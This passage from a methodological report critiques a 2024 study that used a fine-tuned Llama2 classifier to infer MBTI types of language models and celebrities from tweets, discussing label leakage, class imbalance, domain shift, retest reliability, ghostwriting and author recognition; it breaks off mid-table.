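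Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes what the model does. For example, a model that gives the right answer to a true-or-false question 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will always give it at 0. Lin says repeated tests are still needed at a temperature of 0, because answers can vary for technical reasons and companies may update a model without notice.

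More texts don't solve the problem either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks with averaging, from the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature, the model or the scoring method. Researchers have to vary such a choice to find out how much it matters. Testing at one temperature may not be representative for all models, because *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests, found that temperature affected the stability of Big Five scores more in some models than in others.

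### Scores with intervals

A top label leaves out most of what the classifier measured. In the averaging example, leans of 0.05 and 0.4 produce the same top type. A small change in score can also change a letter, as it would for Ben, who scored just below the cutoff.

Researchers could avoid this by reporting the average score for each task and the difference between tasks, each with a confidence interval. Song and colleagues' classifier calculates a probability for each letter, so this would have required little extra work. The intervals would also have shown the effect of small pools. For 200 independent tweets, an estimated lean of 0.2 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.06 to 0.34. If all four leans were at the lower end, 20 percent of sets would get the same full type, compared with 97 percent at the upper end.

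Lin suggests that researchers keep testing until the interval is narrow enough, for example 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. For personality scores from text, this means collecting new texts, because resampling old ones only makes the estimate for the same pool more precise.

Readers also need to know which uncertainty an interval covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, explains that its intervals come from resampling 225 short scenarios 2,000 times, so they reflect the choice of scenarios but not the effect of rewording the prompt. An interval based on one celebrity's tweets would likewise leave out the classifier's systematic errors.

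## Tests of the classifiers on people whose type is known

To find the mistakes a classifier makes consistently, researchers need text by people whose type they already know. Song and colleagues had such text from the forum members they held back, who had stated their types. The classifier got the full type right for 81 percent of these members and got 93.3 percent of the single letters right. It was 94 percent accurate for extraversion or introversion and 93 percent accurate for thinking or feeling. Of the other two pairs, one had a higher accuracy than both of these and one had a lower accuracy.

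The likely reason for such high accuracy is that many of the posts contain the answer.

### Posts that give away the type

PersonalityCafe is a forum about personality types, so its members often mention their own. A classifier can get the type directly from a phrase like "as an INFJ, I need time alone", without using anything else in the writing. This is called label leakage, which means that the training or test text contains words that give away the answer. Testing on members left out of training doesn't prevent it, because their posts mention their types too.

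*Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) looked for leakage in three public datasets. The Kaggle dataset, named after the website that hosts it, is the one Song and colleagues used. PANDORA covers 9,067 Reddit users, and the Twitter dataset, which Plank and Hovy published in 2015, covers 1,500 users. The labels in all three are types that people stated online. Li and colleagues built a smaller, cleaner test set called MBTIBench by taking six people of each type from each dataset, except that PANDORA had only four ESFJs available, for a total of 286 people.

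The researchers removed three kinds of leakage by hand: types or traits named outright, including in test results that members had pasted into posts; jargon from MBTI theory, such as "Te" for extraverted thinking; and results from other tests, such as Big Five scores. Leakage affected 31.2 percent of the Kaggle material, 16.6 percent of PANDORA and 0.6 percent of the Twitter data.

These percentages can't refer to people, because one person out of the 96 from Twitter would already be 1 percent. Li and colleagues probably counted posts or sentences. If they counted posts, about 16 of a typical Kaggle member's 50 posts would contain a leak, and few members would have none. A leak doesn't always match the writer's own type, though, since people on the forum also discuss their friends' types.

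### Results without the type words

The usual remedy is masking, or deleting the type words or replacing them with a placeholder before training. In *Text speaks louder* (2025), Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on posts from a personality forum with and without the type words, and calculated which words influenced the predictions most. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds* that accuracy dropped sharply after masking and that many of the most influential remaining words had nothing to do with personality theory.

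The same models gave more sensible results on student essays labelled with Big Five scores. They linked words such as "family" and "home" to agreeableness. They also linked "hate" to it, which looked like an error until the researchers read the word in context. One student, for example, hated making their parents pay. Text does seem to contain some information about personality, but a classifier is unlikely to rely on it if the text also states the personality label.

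*From Classification to Ranking* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent masked system, PerDet-R1, based on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model about the size of the one Song and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 examples in which a larger model, Qwen-plus, compared possible types and ranked the best three. They then had it rank types for many more people and rewarded it for placing the right type near the top and for getting more letters of its first choice right.

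The table compares PerDet-R1 with the 2024 classifier and two earlier systems, D-DGCN and TrigNet. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced TrigNet, which groups words into psychological categories. The scores for letter pairs are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two letters, so the rarer letter counts as much as the more common one.

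| Classifier | Type words | Kaggle, letter pairs | Kaggle, 16 types | PANDORA, letter pairs | PANDORA, 16 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | no masking described | 91.1 | 74.3 | not tested | not tested |
| PerDet-R1 | masked | 80.6 | 41.3 | 66.1 | 35.1 |
| D-DGCN | masked | 71.4 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 29.7 |
| TrigNet | masked | 70.9 | not reported | 59.0 | not reported |

Even the masked Kaggle scores may be too high. All three masked systems did better on Kaggle than on PANDORA, and Cao and colleagues suggest this is because forum members also use partial types such as "xNTP" and "ExFJ". A filter for the 16 full types misses these, although "xNTP" reveals three of the four letters.

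Comparisons between papers are rough. Song and colleagues give D-DGCN an F1 of 53.5 for letter pairs on the Kaggle data, while Cao and colleagues give it 71.4, so the two teams probably calculated the score differently. Song and colleagues also trained on 81 percent of the members, while TrigNet was trained on 60 percent. But these differences seem too small to explain a 33-point gap on the full types between two classifiers built on models of similar size.

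Two patterns in the 2024 results also suggest leakage. First, the classifier did almost equally well on all four letter pairs, with F1 scores from 89 to 93. TrigNet's scores ranged from 67 for sensing or intuition to 79 for thinking or feeling, which suggests that some letters are harder to infer from style and subject matter. A stated type gives away all four equally well. (Scores near 100 also have less room to differ, so this is weak evidence by itself.)

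Second, the mistakes were concentrated in a minority of members. If the errors on the four letters had been independent, the classifier would have got the full type right for about 76 percent of members, but the actual figure was 81 percent. Suppose it read the type directly from the posts of 70 percent of members and got 78 percent of the letters right for the others, which is about D-DGCN's accuracy in Song and colleagues' comparison. It would then get 93.4 percent of all letters right (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.78) and 81.1 percent of the full types (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.78⁴), almost exactly the published figures. Other explanations also fit. For example, some people may write in a way that is more typical of their type.

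Leakage is therefore a likely reason for the high accuracy, but nobody has proved it. Song and colleagues could find out by masking the type words, retraining the four copies and repeating the test.

### How reliable the stated types are

Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better or worse than it is. People may have taken a poor online test or chosen a type they liked. Li and colleagues therefore had human readers judge the MBTIBench texts again.

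Under the guidelines, which psychology PhD students helped write, exclamation marks and mentions of social activities are signs of extraversion, while hedging and frequent use of "I" are signs of introversion. Conventional grammar counts towards judging, and casual writing with lapses in grammar counts towards perceiving. Three annotators with degrees in English practised on sets of 16 texts until they agreed well enough. They then read each person's cleaned posts and chose one of four answers for each letter pair, such as strong E, weak E, weak I or strong I. Li and colleagues checked the answers and sent less than 15 percent of the texts back to be reread.

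An algorithm combined the three annotators' answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each pair, giving less weight to answers that an annotator often got wrong. More people scored near the middle, as Ben did, than at the extremes.

Trained annotators disagreed with about 29 percent of the self-reported labels in the study by Li and colleagues, who concluded that those labels were incorrect. That conclusion is too strong, because the annotators judged how the posts read, not what the writers were like. A shy person may be lively online without their stated type being wrong. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Fleiss's kappa was between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

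The 2024 classifier agreed with members' stated letters 93 percent of the time. That accuracy looks even more unusual because human readers who had only the cleaned posts disagreed with many of the stated letters.

Language models without special training had trouble with MBTIBench too. Li and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with four kinds of prompt each. None of the 24 combinations of model and prompt did better on judging or perceiving than giving everyone the average score, but some did clearly better on thinking or feeling.

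### Rare types in the training data

The forum members in the Kaggle data are an unusual group, with about 77 percent introverts and 86 percent intuitives. The other two pairs are more balanced, with 54 percent feeling and 60 percent perceiving types. If the four letters were independent, about 1,880 of the 8,675 members would be INFPs and only about 50 would be ESTJs. Around 40 of these ESTJs would be in the training data and five in the final test. One mistake in the test would then change the accuracy for ESTJs by 20 percentage points, so we can infer almost nothing about this type from the overall accuracy of 81 percent.

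The imbalance also affects how the classifier treats ambiguous text. Suppose a certain way of writing is three times as common among sensing types as among intuitive types. In a group with equal numbers of both, someone who writes this way has a 75 percent chance of being a sensing type. On the forum, intuitives outnumber sensing types by about 6.2 to 1, so the chance is only 32 percent, and a well-trained classifier answers N. It should answer S only if the evidence favours S by more than about 6.2 to 1, and E only if the evidence favours E by more than about 3.3 to 1.

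Some classifiers do no better than giving everyone the most common label. Yang and colleagues tested an older method, a support vector machine, on PANDORA, where 89 percent of users are intuitives (N). Its macro-F1 for sensing or intuition was 46.9, almost exactly what it would have scored by answering N for everyone.

A classifier trained on this forum would therefore tend to assign types beginning with IN to any text with few clues to the writer's type. The posts of all eight celebrities were classified as such types. The celebrities may really be introverted intuitives, but we would also expect this result if their tweets contained few useful clues.

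The same explanation doesn't work for the ESTJ labels on Llama 2's posts, because the training data made this type such an unlikely prediction. The posts must have contained strong signs of E and S as the classifier had learned to recognise them on the forum, but these signs may mean something else in a tweet.

### From forum posts to tweets

Domain shift is a difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it is used on. The 2024 classifier was trained on conversations among people interested in personality, and Song and colleagues applied it to tweets about news, Bitcoin and football. Most obviously, the tweets lack the type words. If the classifier relied on those words for most forum members, it had to use weaker clues for nearly all tweets. Its accuracy on tweets would then be closer to its unknown accuracy on masked posts than to 93 percent.

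Tweets are also harder to use for other reasons. Li and colleagues classed 43 percent of the Twitter material as noise, such as links, garbled characters and texts that were too short, compared with 16 percent of the Kaggle material. The annotators also changed more people from thinking to feeling than the reverse on Twitter, but more from feeling to thinking on Kaggle and PANDORA. Li and colleagues attribute this to the emotional content of tweets and the more analytical discussions on the other two sites. The samples were small, but if the pattern is real, a thinking type on Twitter may sound like a feeling type on the forum. A classifier trained on the forum would then label too many Twitter users as feeling types.

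The PANDORA results don't measure how accurate a classifier is on a new site without retraining, because Cao and colleagues trained a version of their system on PANDORA before testing it there. Without that training, accuracy would probably be even lower. Song and colleagues could have measured the loss on the Twitter dataset of 1,500 people with stated types, which had been public for years. They didn't, so nobody knows how often their classifier correctly identifies a person's type from a set of tweets.

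### Scores compared with questionnaires

Big Five studies give a better idea of what text can reveal, because the writers also took a questionnaire and researchers can compare two continuous scores, one from the text and one from the questionnaire. They usually report the correlation between the two.

Peters and Matz, in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score Facebook status updates without examples or special training ("zero-shot"). The published version describes a sample of 1,000 adults, each with 200 updates averaging about 17 words and a completed 100-item questionnaire. The correlation between the models' scores and the questionnaire scores averaged .29, ranging from .22 to .33.

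Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave ChatGPT-4 a similar task. According to 360info, they used more than 2,400 student essays and the X feeds of nearly 300 people. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports their correlations as about .25 to .40.

Interviews have produced lower figures. Zhu (2025) had four models, including GPT-5 mini, score 555 semi-structured interviews. The models gave nearly the same scores when they repeated the task, but the scores correlated only weakly with the interviewees' own ratings (.27 at most). *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* reports even weaker correlations for GPT-5 mini on 518 interviews, from −.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness.

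The questionnaire may partly explain the low correlations. Zhu used the BFI-10, which has only two items per trait, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) argues that such short tests give coarse scores and weaker results. Random error in a questionnaire lowers every correlation with its scores. If 60 percent of the variance in the scores is genuine, a correlation of .40 with the underlying trait shrinks to about .31 (.40 × √.60). But this kind of error can't reduce a substantial correlation to near zero.

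The most favourable results come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), in which seven commercial models scored recordings of people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established methods did, including ratings by other people. Averaging the scores of all seven models worked best. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, which suggests that they reflect more than how a person fills in a questionnaire.

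According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study covered just over 160 people, and the models answered personality questions as each speaker would. The university also claims that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. But it explains that the study didn't compare the models with friends or family, so this claim must rest on figures from other research.

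The kind of text probably matters a great deal. Someone who talks about their day may mention that they worried all morning or avoided a party, which is close to answering a questionnaire. A tweet about a football result contains much less of this kind of information. Wright and colleagues' success therefore shows that external evaluation can work for people, but not that it works for the tweets in the 2024 study.

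Training models for the task can also help. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, scores from zero-shot models agreed least with self-reports, and agreement rose as the researchers adapted the models more closely to the task.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Moreno and colleagues combined studies of earlier computer methods. Schreiber calls its results promising, but adds that psychological research on life stories gives no particular reason to expect them to correlate strongly with traits.

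### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of .30 is useful in research on large groups but of little use for judging an individual. The text score accounts for only 9 percent of the variance in the questionnaire score. Suppose both scores follow bell curves and we split each in the middle, as the MBTI does. The share of people who land in the same half on both is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This is also the chance that the more extraverted of two random people has the higher text score.

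| Correlation | Same half on one trait | Same half on four independent traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| .16 | 55% | 9% |
| .30 | 60% | 13% |
| .40 | 63% | 16% |
| .80 | 80% | 40% |
| .98 | 94% | 77% |

A text score that correlates .30 with the questionnaire correctly places 60 percent of people above or below average, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It is more accurate for people with extreme scores. But among the tenth of people whose writing seems most extraverted, about 29 percent would score below average on the questionnaire.

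Accuracy is similarly modest in studies that sort people into levels. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models placed between 14 and 42 percent of people at the right level (low, moderate or high), depending on the model and trait. The highest kappa was 0.058, which is barely above chance agreement.

The 2024 classifier's accuracy of 93 percent is hard to reconcile with any of these figures. The fairest pair to compare is thinking or feeling, because the forum is split almost evenly between the two. On that pair, 93 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .98. Even the MBTI questionnaire's retest correlations are lower, at .57 to .81. With a cut in the middle, they imply that between 69 and 80 percent of people would get the same letter twice.

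A score of 93 percent is still possible. Forum members don't take a new test each time they post, and someone who has thought of themselves as an INFJ for years may write about the subjects INFJs on the forum like to discuss. The classifier may have learned to recognise this chosen identity, whether or not the posts contain the type words. That would not be the same as recognising personality, and it would be of little use for a celebrity who has never visited the forum.

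## Public figures as a human baseline

Song and colleagues didn't know the celebrities' personality types, but they didn't need to, because they only checked whether the labels stayed the same from posts to comments. A classifier that gave everyone the same label would pass that check, so a good human baseline should also show that the classifier gives different people different labels.

### Eight celebrities, three labels

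Seven of the eight celebrities got INFJ as their most frequent type for posts, and six did for comments. Because INFJ is so common, the most frequent type for one celebrity's posts matches that for a different celebrity's comments in 36 of the 56 possible pairings, or 64 percent. When the posts and comments come from the same person, the types match in 7 of 8 cases, or 88 percent.

If someone had assigned the eight sets of comments to the celebrities at random, at least five of the eight would always have matched. Seven would have matched one time in eight, and seven matched in the actual study.

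Cohen's kappa corrects for such matches. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is 7/8, or 0.875. If posts and comments were each drawn from a celebrity independently at random, both would be INFJ with a probability of 7/8 × 6/8 and both INTJ with a probability of 1/8 × 1/8, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.672. ENTJ adds nothing to this total because it is a top label only in comments. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.672)/(1 − 0.672), or 0.62.

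That respectable result depends entirely on Celebrity I, the only one labelled INTJ. Without this person, all seven sets of posts and six of the seven sets of comments are labelled INFJ. Observed and expected agreement are then both 6/7, so kappa is zero, and a program that labelled every set of posts INFJ without reading them would have done equally well.

For six of the eight celebrities, the most frequent and second most frequent types were each the same in posts and comments. When one celebrity's posts are paired with another's comments, both types match in only 11 of the 56 pairings, or 20 percent. Randomly shuffling the comments among the celebrities would produce six such matches only once in 420 shuffles. The classifier therefore seems to pick up something that differs between the accounts.

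It is unclear whether the classifier is detecting personality. Song and colleagues chose celebrities from different fields, and a chef may tweet about food in both posts and comments. A classifier that responds to topic would then give both similar labels. The second type may also have come up in only a few of the 100 sets.

The same result would have been much more convincing with a more varied group. If the eight celebrities' posts had been split evenly among four types, and seven of the eight had kept their type in comments, kappa would have been 0.83. The actual check shows that the labels were consistent but gives little evidence that the classifier can tell people apart.

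### How consistent people are

The check also relies on people keeping the same personality type, but many get a different type when they retake the MBTI questionnaire. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) cites 11 groups who took it twice, in which between 24 and 61 percent of people got the same four letters both times, with a median of 40 percent. Typically, about another 37 percent changed one letter. In a separate study, 47 percent kept their type after five weeks. The Council concluded that such a test at best captures a person's current state.

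Defenders of the test cite better figures from the Myers & Briggs Foundation. Its *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* gives correlations of .81 to .86 between the first and second scores of 1,721 adults who took a recent version twice within 6 to 15 weeks. The foundation promotes the test, so it has an interest in the result. But its figures are compatible with the Council's, because they describe continuous scores while the Council's describe types. We can convert between the two if we assume that the scores follow bell curves, that each scale is divided in the middle and that the four scales are independent.

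| People retested | Interval | Correlations of scores | Implied share with the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 people, Schaubhut and colleagues | more than a year | .61 to .78 | 33% |
| 70 people, Schaubhut and colleagues | up to 3 weeks | .65 to .81 | 36% |
| 1,721 people, Myers & Briggs Foundation | 6 to 15 weeks | .81 to .86 | 41–47% |
| National sample from 1998, cited by Schaubhut and colleagues | 4 weeks | .94 to .97 | 66% |

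Even with the highest correlations, which are far above the others, a third of people would get a different type after a month. The foundation's own figures imply that more than half would, which is close to what the Council found.

The celebrities were more consistent than people usually are when they answer the official questionnaire. If each celebrity had a 40 percent chance of keeping all four letters, seven or more of the eight would do so less than 1 percent of the time. But the most frequent of 100 labels is steadier than a single label, and a classifier that gives nearly everyone INFJ will rarely change a person's type, so this result doesn't show that tweets reveal personality better than a questionnaire.

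Continuous scores are steadier. Wang and colleagues retested a human group after two weeks and found correlations from .716 to .931 across Big Five and MBTI scales. But people remember some of their answers after two weeks and still have the same idea of themselves, which can raise the correlations. Scores from text avoid this problem because they don't rely on questionnaire answers.

The best-known figures on the stability of personality scores from text come from Facebook. Park and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic personality assessment through social media language*, trained a program on the writing and Big Five questionnaires of 66,732 users and tested it on 4,824 others. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* reports how the program's scores for the same person correlated over time. From one six-month period to the next, correlations ranged from .62 for neuroticism to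 .74 for openness, and they were lower for periods further apart. If each trait were split at the median, a person would stay in the same half 71 to 77 percent of the time. For four independent traits this stable, only about 26 to 34 percent of people would stay in the same half on all four.

These correlations are still substantial, so people's writing has some lasting character. They are well below 1, possibly because people change, they write about different things, and the program makes mistakes. The figures can't separate these causes.

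People's behaviour varies even more from one moment to the next. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. Each person's behaviour varied more over time than average behaviour varied between people, particularly for extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", so a quiet person is sometimes very talkative. Yet people's scores on an ordinary trait questionnaire predicted their average behaviour.

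A short calculation shows how both can be true. Since only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary behaviour is between people in the findings that Bauditz and colleagues cite, two random moments from one person's life have a correlation of only .18 to .33. For averages of n moments, the expected correlation is:

r_n = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation rises to between .92 and .96 when each average includes 50 moments, so we can learn quite a lot about people from 50 moments but very little from one.

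This holds only if both averages come from the same mix of situations. A teacher may be talkative at school and quiet at home, and posts and comments are also different situations. Song and colleagues needed a person's average to stay the same when the task changes, but the research on people supports only the premise that it stays much the same in similar circumstances.

A useful baseline would show how much an ordinary person's score changes between posts and comments, so that researchers could see whether a model's score changes more.

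### Where a "known" personality comes from

To test a classifier's accuracy, researchers need a score to compare its labels with, even for public figures whose personalities seem well known. They can get that score from several sources.

A questionnaire is the most direct source for a public figure's personality type, but few celebrities fill one in for researchers, so the type usually comes from an interview or a remark online. People's stated types can differ from their test results, even when they know the theory well. The National Research Council cites two studies in which analysts trained in Jung's ideas stated their own types and also took the MBTI. They agreed with the test almost perfectly on extraversion-introversion, but only 43 percent agreed with it on that scale as well as on sensing-intuition and thinking-feeling. Agreement was weaker still in studies of people who knew less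 about Jung.

Experts can also rate a public figure from biographies, speeches and interviews. They know what the traits mean, and researchers can check whether several experts agree. But experts who have never met the person rely on the public record, and the same biography may mislead them all. Their ratings can also be hard to get. In *Project Hyperion Part I*, a 2026 attempt to infer dead authors' personalities from their prose, the blogger philosophybear complains that several datasets of rated historical figures exist but none are public.

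Crowd votes are easier to find, because fans assign personality types to celebrities on public websites. The blogger philosophybear found H. G. Wells and Bram Stoker listed as introverts in one such database, and thinks this is incompatible with their biographies. Voters probably assumed that anyone who writes with psychological depth must be an introvert. A text classifier could easily make the same mistake, and the votes would then appear to confirm its labels even though both were wrong.

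Finally, researchers can ask a sample of the public to rate each figure on a standard questionnaire. This measures reputation well, with known margins of error, but reputation is a poor substitute for personality if the figure has worked hard to create a public image.

### A reputation from a name alone

Language models contain a lot of information about people's reputations. For *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) selected 300 of the most popular public figures on Wikipedia, all born since 1900. They asked 600 people to each rate ten figures on likability and on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. They dropped 74 figures whom fewer than ten raters recognised, which left 226 with about 19 ratings each.

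GPT-3 represents a name as a list of 12,288 numbers, called an embedding. Names or words with similar meanings have similar lists. Cao and Kosinski fitted a formula that used these numbers to predict the average ratings. They fitted it on 95 percent of the figures at a time and tested it on the rest, so it was always tested on people left out of the fitting. The formula used only the figures' names, not anything they had written or said.

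The correlation between predictions and ratings ranged from .70 to .80, or from .78 to .88 after correcting for random error in the ratings. Part of this came from likability, gender and year of birth. Likability correlated at .89 with perceived agreeableness, so the agreeableness ratings mostly reflected how much the raters liked the person. When Cao and Kosinski removed the influence of all three variables, the corrected correlations fell to between .53 and .70. These are still high, which suggests that the embeddings captured more than a general opinion of the person.

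Later that year, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024) dropped the formula. It gave GPT-4 a name and a statement such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic", and asked how far most people would agree, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each question had its own session, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. GPT-4's correlations with the public's ratings ranged from .76 for openness to .87 for agreeableness. A single human rater's correlation with the average was only .56 to .66, so GPT-4 predicted public opinion better than one member of the public did.

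Cao and Kosinski call this perceived personality, and they acknowledge that the cues in a model's training data may not reflect what public figures are really like. We can't tell from their results how accurate the reputations are. If reputation correlated .40 with a person's actual trait, and GPT-4's rating depended only on reputation, even the best of these ratings would correlate only about .35 with the trait (.87 × .40).

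The results also set a standard for any classifier meant to infer public figures' personalities from their writing. Even if its scores had a correlation of .75 with the public's ratings, a model given only the figures' names could do as well. To show that the text adds anything, researchers would have to compare both methods on the same people.

### Who writes the tweets

The human baseline also requires that the public figures wrote their own tweets. Many public figures employ staff to run their accounts or draft some of their posts. Song and colleagues describe no attempt to remove tweets written by staff. They also withheld the celebrities' names, so readers cannot check who wrote the tweets.

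Shared authorship could make an account look less consistent than its owner. Suppose a celebrity's own tweets lean 0.4 standard deviations towards introversion, and an assistant's lean 0.2 towards extraversion. The assistant writes three quarters of the posts but none of the comments. The average post then leans 0.05 towards extraversion (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4). In the averaging example used earlier, nearly two thirds of the sets of 50 posts would get an E, while almost every set of comments would get an I. The account's top label would therefore differ between posts and comments, even if neither writer had changed.

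Ghostwriting could also make an account look more consistent. If the same assistant writes everything, the labels may be very stable, but they describe the assistant. A team with a style guide could also produce steady labels for years, even as its members change. Such an account has a stable persona in the sense this report asks about, because the same character appears in its text, but it isn't evidence about any one person's personality.

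Celebrity VI's top label changed from INFJ to ENTJ. The account may have more than one writer, its owner may behave differently in conversation, or the classifier may have made a mistake. A researcher with access to the owner could ask who writes for the account. Otherwise, a first step would be to compare habits such as punctuation, sentence length and common words across the account's posts. Two clear clusters would suggest two writers, though one person may also write differently on a phone than in a prepared announcement.

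Public figures are a convenient human baseline because they have written so much in public, but using them has serious drawbacks. Ordinary users avoid most of these because they usually write their own posts and can take a questionnaire.

### Scoring models that recognise the author

Removing the author's name from a text doesn't always make it anonymous. philosophybear describes LUAR, a program that identifies authors mainly by their style. Given new writing by one of 100,000 Reddit users, it includes the right person in its top eight guesses 65 percent of the time. Eight random guesses would do so less than 0.01 percent of the time.

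A large language model's training data may also include a celebrity's old tweets, along with thousands of articles about the celebrity. If the model recognises the writer, it can base its score on the writer's reputation instead of the text. That score might agree closely with public opinion, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model had found signs of personality in the writing.

Recognition would also distort a comparison between people and models. A celebrity has the same reputation in posts and comments, so a scoring model that relied on reputation would give both the same type and make celebrities look more consistent than their writing is. Llama 2's tweets have no famous author to recognise, so their labels would not become more consistent in this way.

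This was probably a minor problem in the 2024 study. Song and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the types of anonymous forum members, so it was not trained to link celebrities to types. But the classifier was built from Llama2-7B, whose training data may have included the celebrities' tweets. The researchers limited the language models' source material to November 2023, but they mention no such limit for the celebrities' tweets.

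The risk is greater when researchers use a large general-purpose model as the rater. They could ask it to name the author of each text and see whether its scores are closer to the author's reputation when it guesses right. They could also get a second set of scores from the name alone, as Cao and Kosinski did with GPT-4, and check whether the text predicts anything beyond what those scores predict.

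Recognition can be a problem with unknown writers too. philosophybear mentions an unnamed 2025 journal article in which researchers trained and tested a classifier on different comments by the same people. The classifier could then identify the writer of a test comment and repeat the personality label it had learned for that person. It would appear to recognise introverts but would fail on anyone new. Song and colleagues avoided this mistake by putting all of each forum member's posts into either the training set or the test set.

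### Ratings that repeat almost perfectly

In *Project Hyperion*, philosophybear had Claude Opus 4.8 rate 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880 on the six HEXACO traits. These resemble the Big Five but add honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. When Claude repeated the ratings, their reliability was about .98. As philosophybear points out, this means only that the estimates are stable from run to run. GPT-4's ratings of public figures were almost as reliable when repeated, at .95 to .98.

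Philosophybear also found most of the ratings plausible. The exception was the novelist Eden Phillpotts, whom Claude placed at the 59th percentile for honesty-humility although he allegedly abused his daughter. The blogger suspects that the allegation became known too late to change what biographers had written. If so, running the model more times would only have reproduced the biographers' opinion.

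The main experiment tested how well the authors' prose predicted these ratings. philosophybear took 15 random passages from each of about 12 books per author and converted them into numbers with LUAR and a second program that measures subject matter. A formula then predicted Claude's ratings of authors who were not used to fit it. For emotionality, the predictions accounted for 68 percent of the variance after a correction for random error, equivalent to a correlation of .82.

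That is much higher than the correlations between scores from text and scores from questionnaires. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored people from two years of Facebook posts. The correlations with people's own questionnaire answers ranged from only .18 to .31, even after the researchers averaged the scores across both years and both models and corrected for error in the questionnaire.

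philosophybear doesn't believe the .82 either, at least as a measure of real emotionality. Claude had read the authors' books, and so had the biographers it learned from. A novelist who writes emotional scenes may get a reputation for being emotional, whatever they were like at home. The formula would then be predicting a stereotype of the author from the same prose that had created it.

A small follow-up fits this suspicion. When philosophybear asked Claude to explain its ratings, the explanations referred to the books much more often for emotionality than for honesty-humility. The prose also predicted emotionality ratings almost a quarter less well when Claude had to explain them, while the results for honesty-humility stayed the same. Explaining a rating may have made Claude rely more on the author's life. The blogger presents this as a guess, and the test was brief.

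Part of the gap could have a less suspicious explanation. philosophybear cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, in which word counts predicted other people's ratings of a writer far better than the writer's self-ratings. Other people may notice real traits that the writer doesn't report. They may also be judging the same words the program counts. Either could produce a high correlation between a text score and a reputation.

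philosophybear got much weaker results from Reddit users who had stated their own MBTI types. The blogger blames both the labels and the amount of text. The Victorian authors had each supplied nearly 18,000 words of edited prose, whereas the Reddit users averaged about 2,500 words, and their median comment was 21 words long. Fifty tweets of that length, the amount behind each label in the 2024 study, would come to only 1,050 words.

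## Human and machine text under the same scoring tool

Scoring people and models with the same classifier gives a fair comparison only if their writing tasks are similar and the classifier works equally well on both kinds of text. Neither condition clearly held in the 2024 study. Later researchers have matched the tasks more closely, but people and models still write differently, and a classifier may wrongly score that as a difference in personality.

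### Unequal tasks

Song and colleagues had the models write posts about assigned news events and comments on ten other topics, so the subject changed along with the kind of text. Celebrities often stay on the same subject, as when a footballer posts about a match and then answers fans' questions about it. They also have a life to write about and an audience that knows them, and they can ignore tweets that don't interest them, whereas the models had to answer all 5,000.

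Personality scores can change a lot with the subject of the text. When Sotto Porat and Rabinovich scored people's comments on Reddit, extraversion was lowest in forums like those on books, poetry and meditation, and neuroticism was highest in forums like those for PTSD, ADHD and new parents. They took this as a sign that the classifier works, and anxious people may visit some forums more than others. But the models' scores also varied by forum, even though each model wrote in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, scored low on neuroticism in forums about backpacking and simple living.

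Two of Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's examples show how large the effect can be. In a thread about PTSD and memory loss, a person's reply scored 0.677 for neuroticism, Claude's 0.714 and Llama 3.3's 0.650. In a thread about simple holidays, a person's reply scored 0.376, GPT-4.1's 0.364 and Qwen's 0.296. Scores differed by about 0.3 between the threads but by no more than 0.08 within either. They chose these examples to illustrate high and low scores, so most threads probably differ less.

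The change in Llama 2's labels may therefore reflect the subject or the register, which is the style that suits a kind of text, such as a news announcement or a friendly reply. Song and colleagues could easily check this by running their classifier on the event summaries and on the tweets the models answered. If the classifier labeled the summaries ESTJ, the models' ESTJ label probably came from their source material.

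### A matched design

A better experiment would give people and models the same material and vary the subject separately from the form. Every writer would write posts about the news, posts about everyday topics such as food, and replies to other people's tweets on both. Suppose a model then gets these average scores on one scale, where positive scores mean extraverted and the cutoff is 0:

| Subject | Posts | Replies |
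|---|---|---|
| News | 0.4 | 0.3 |
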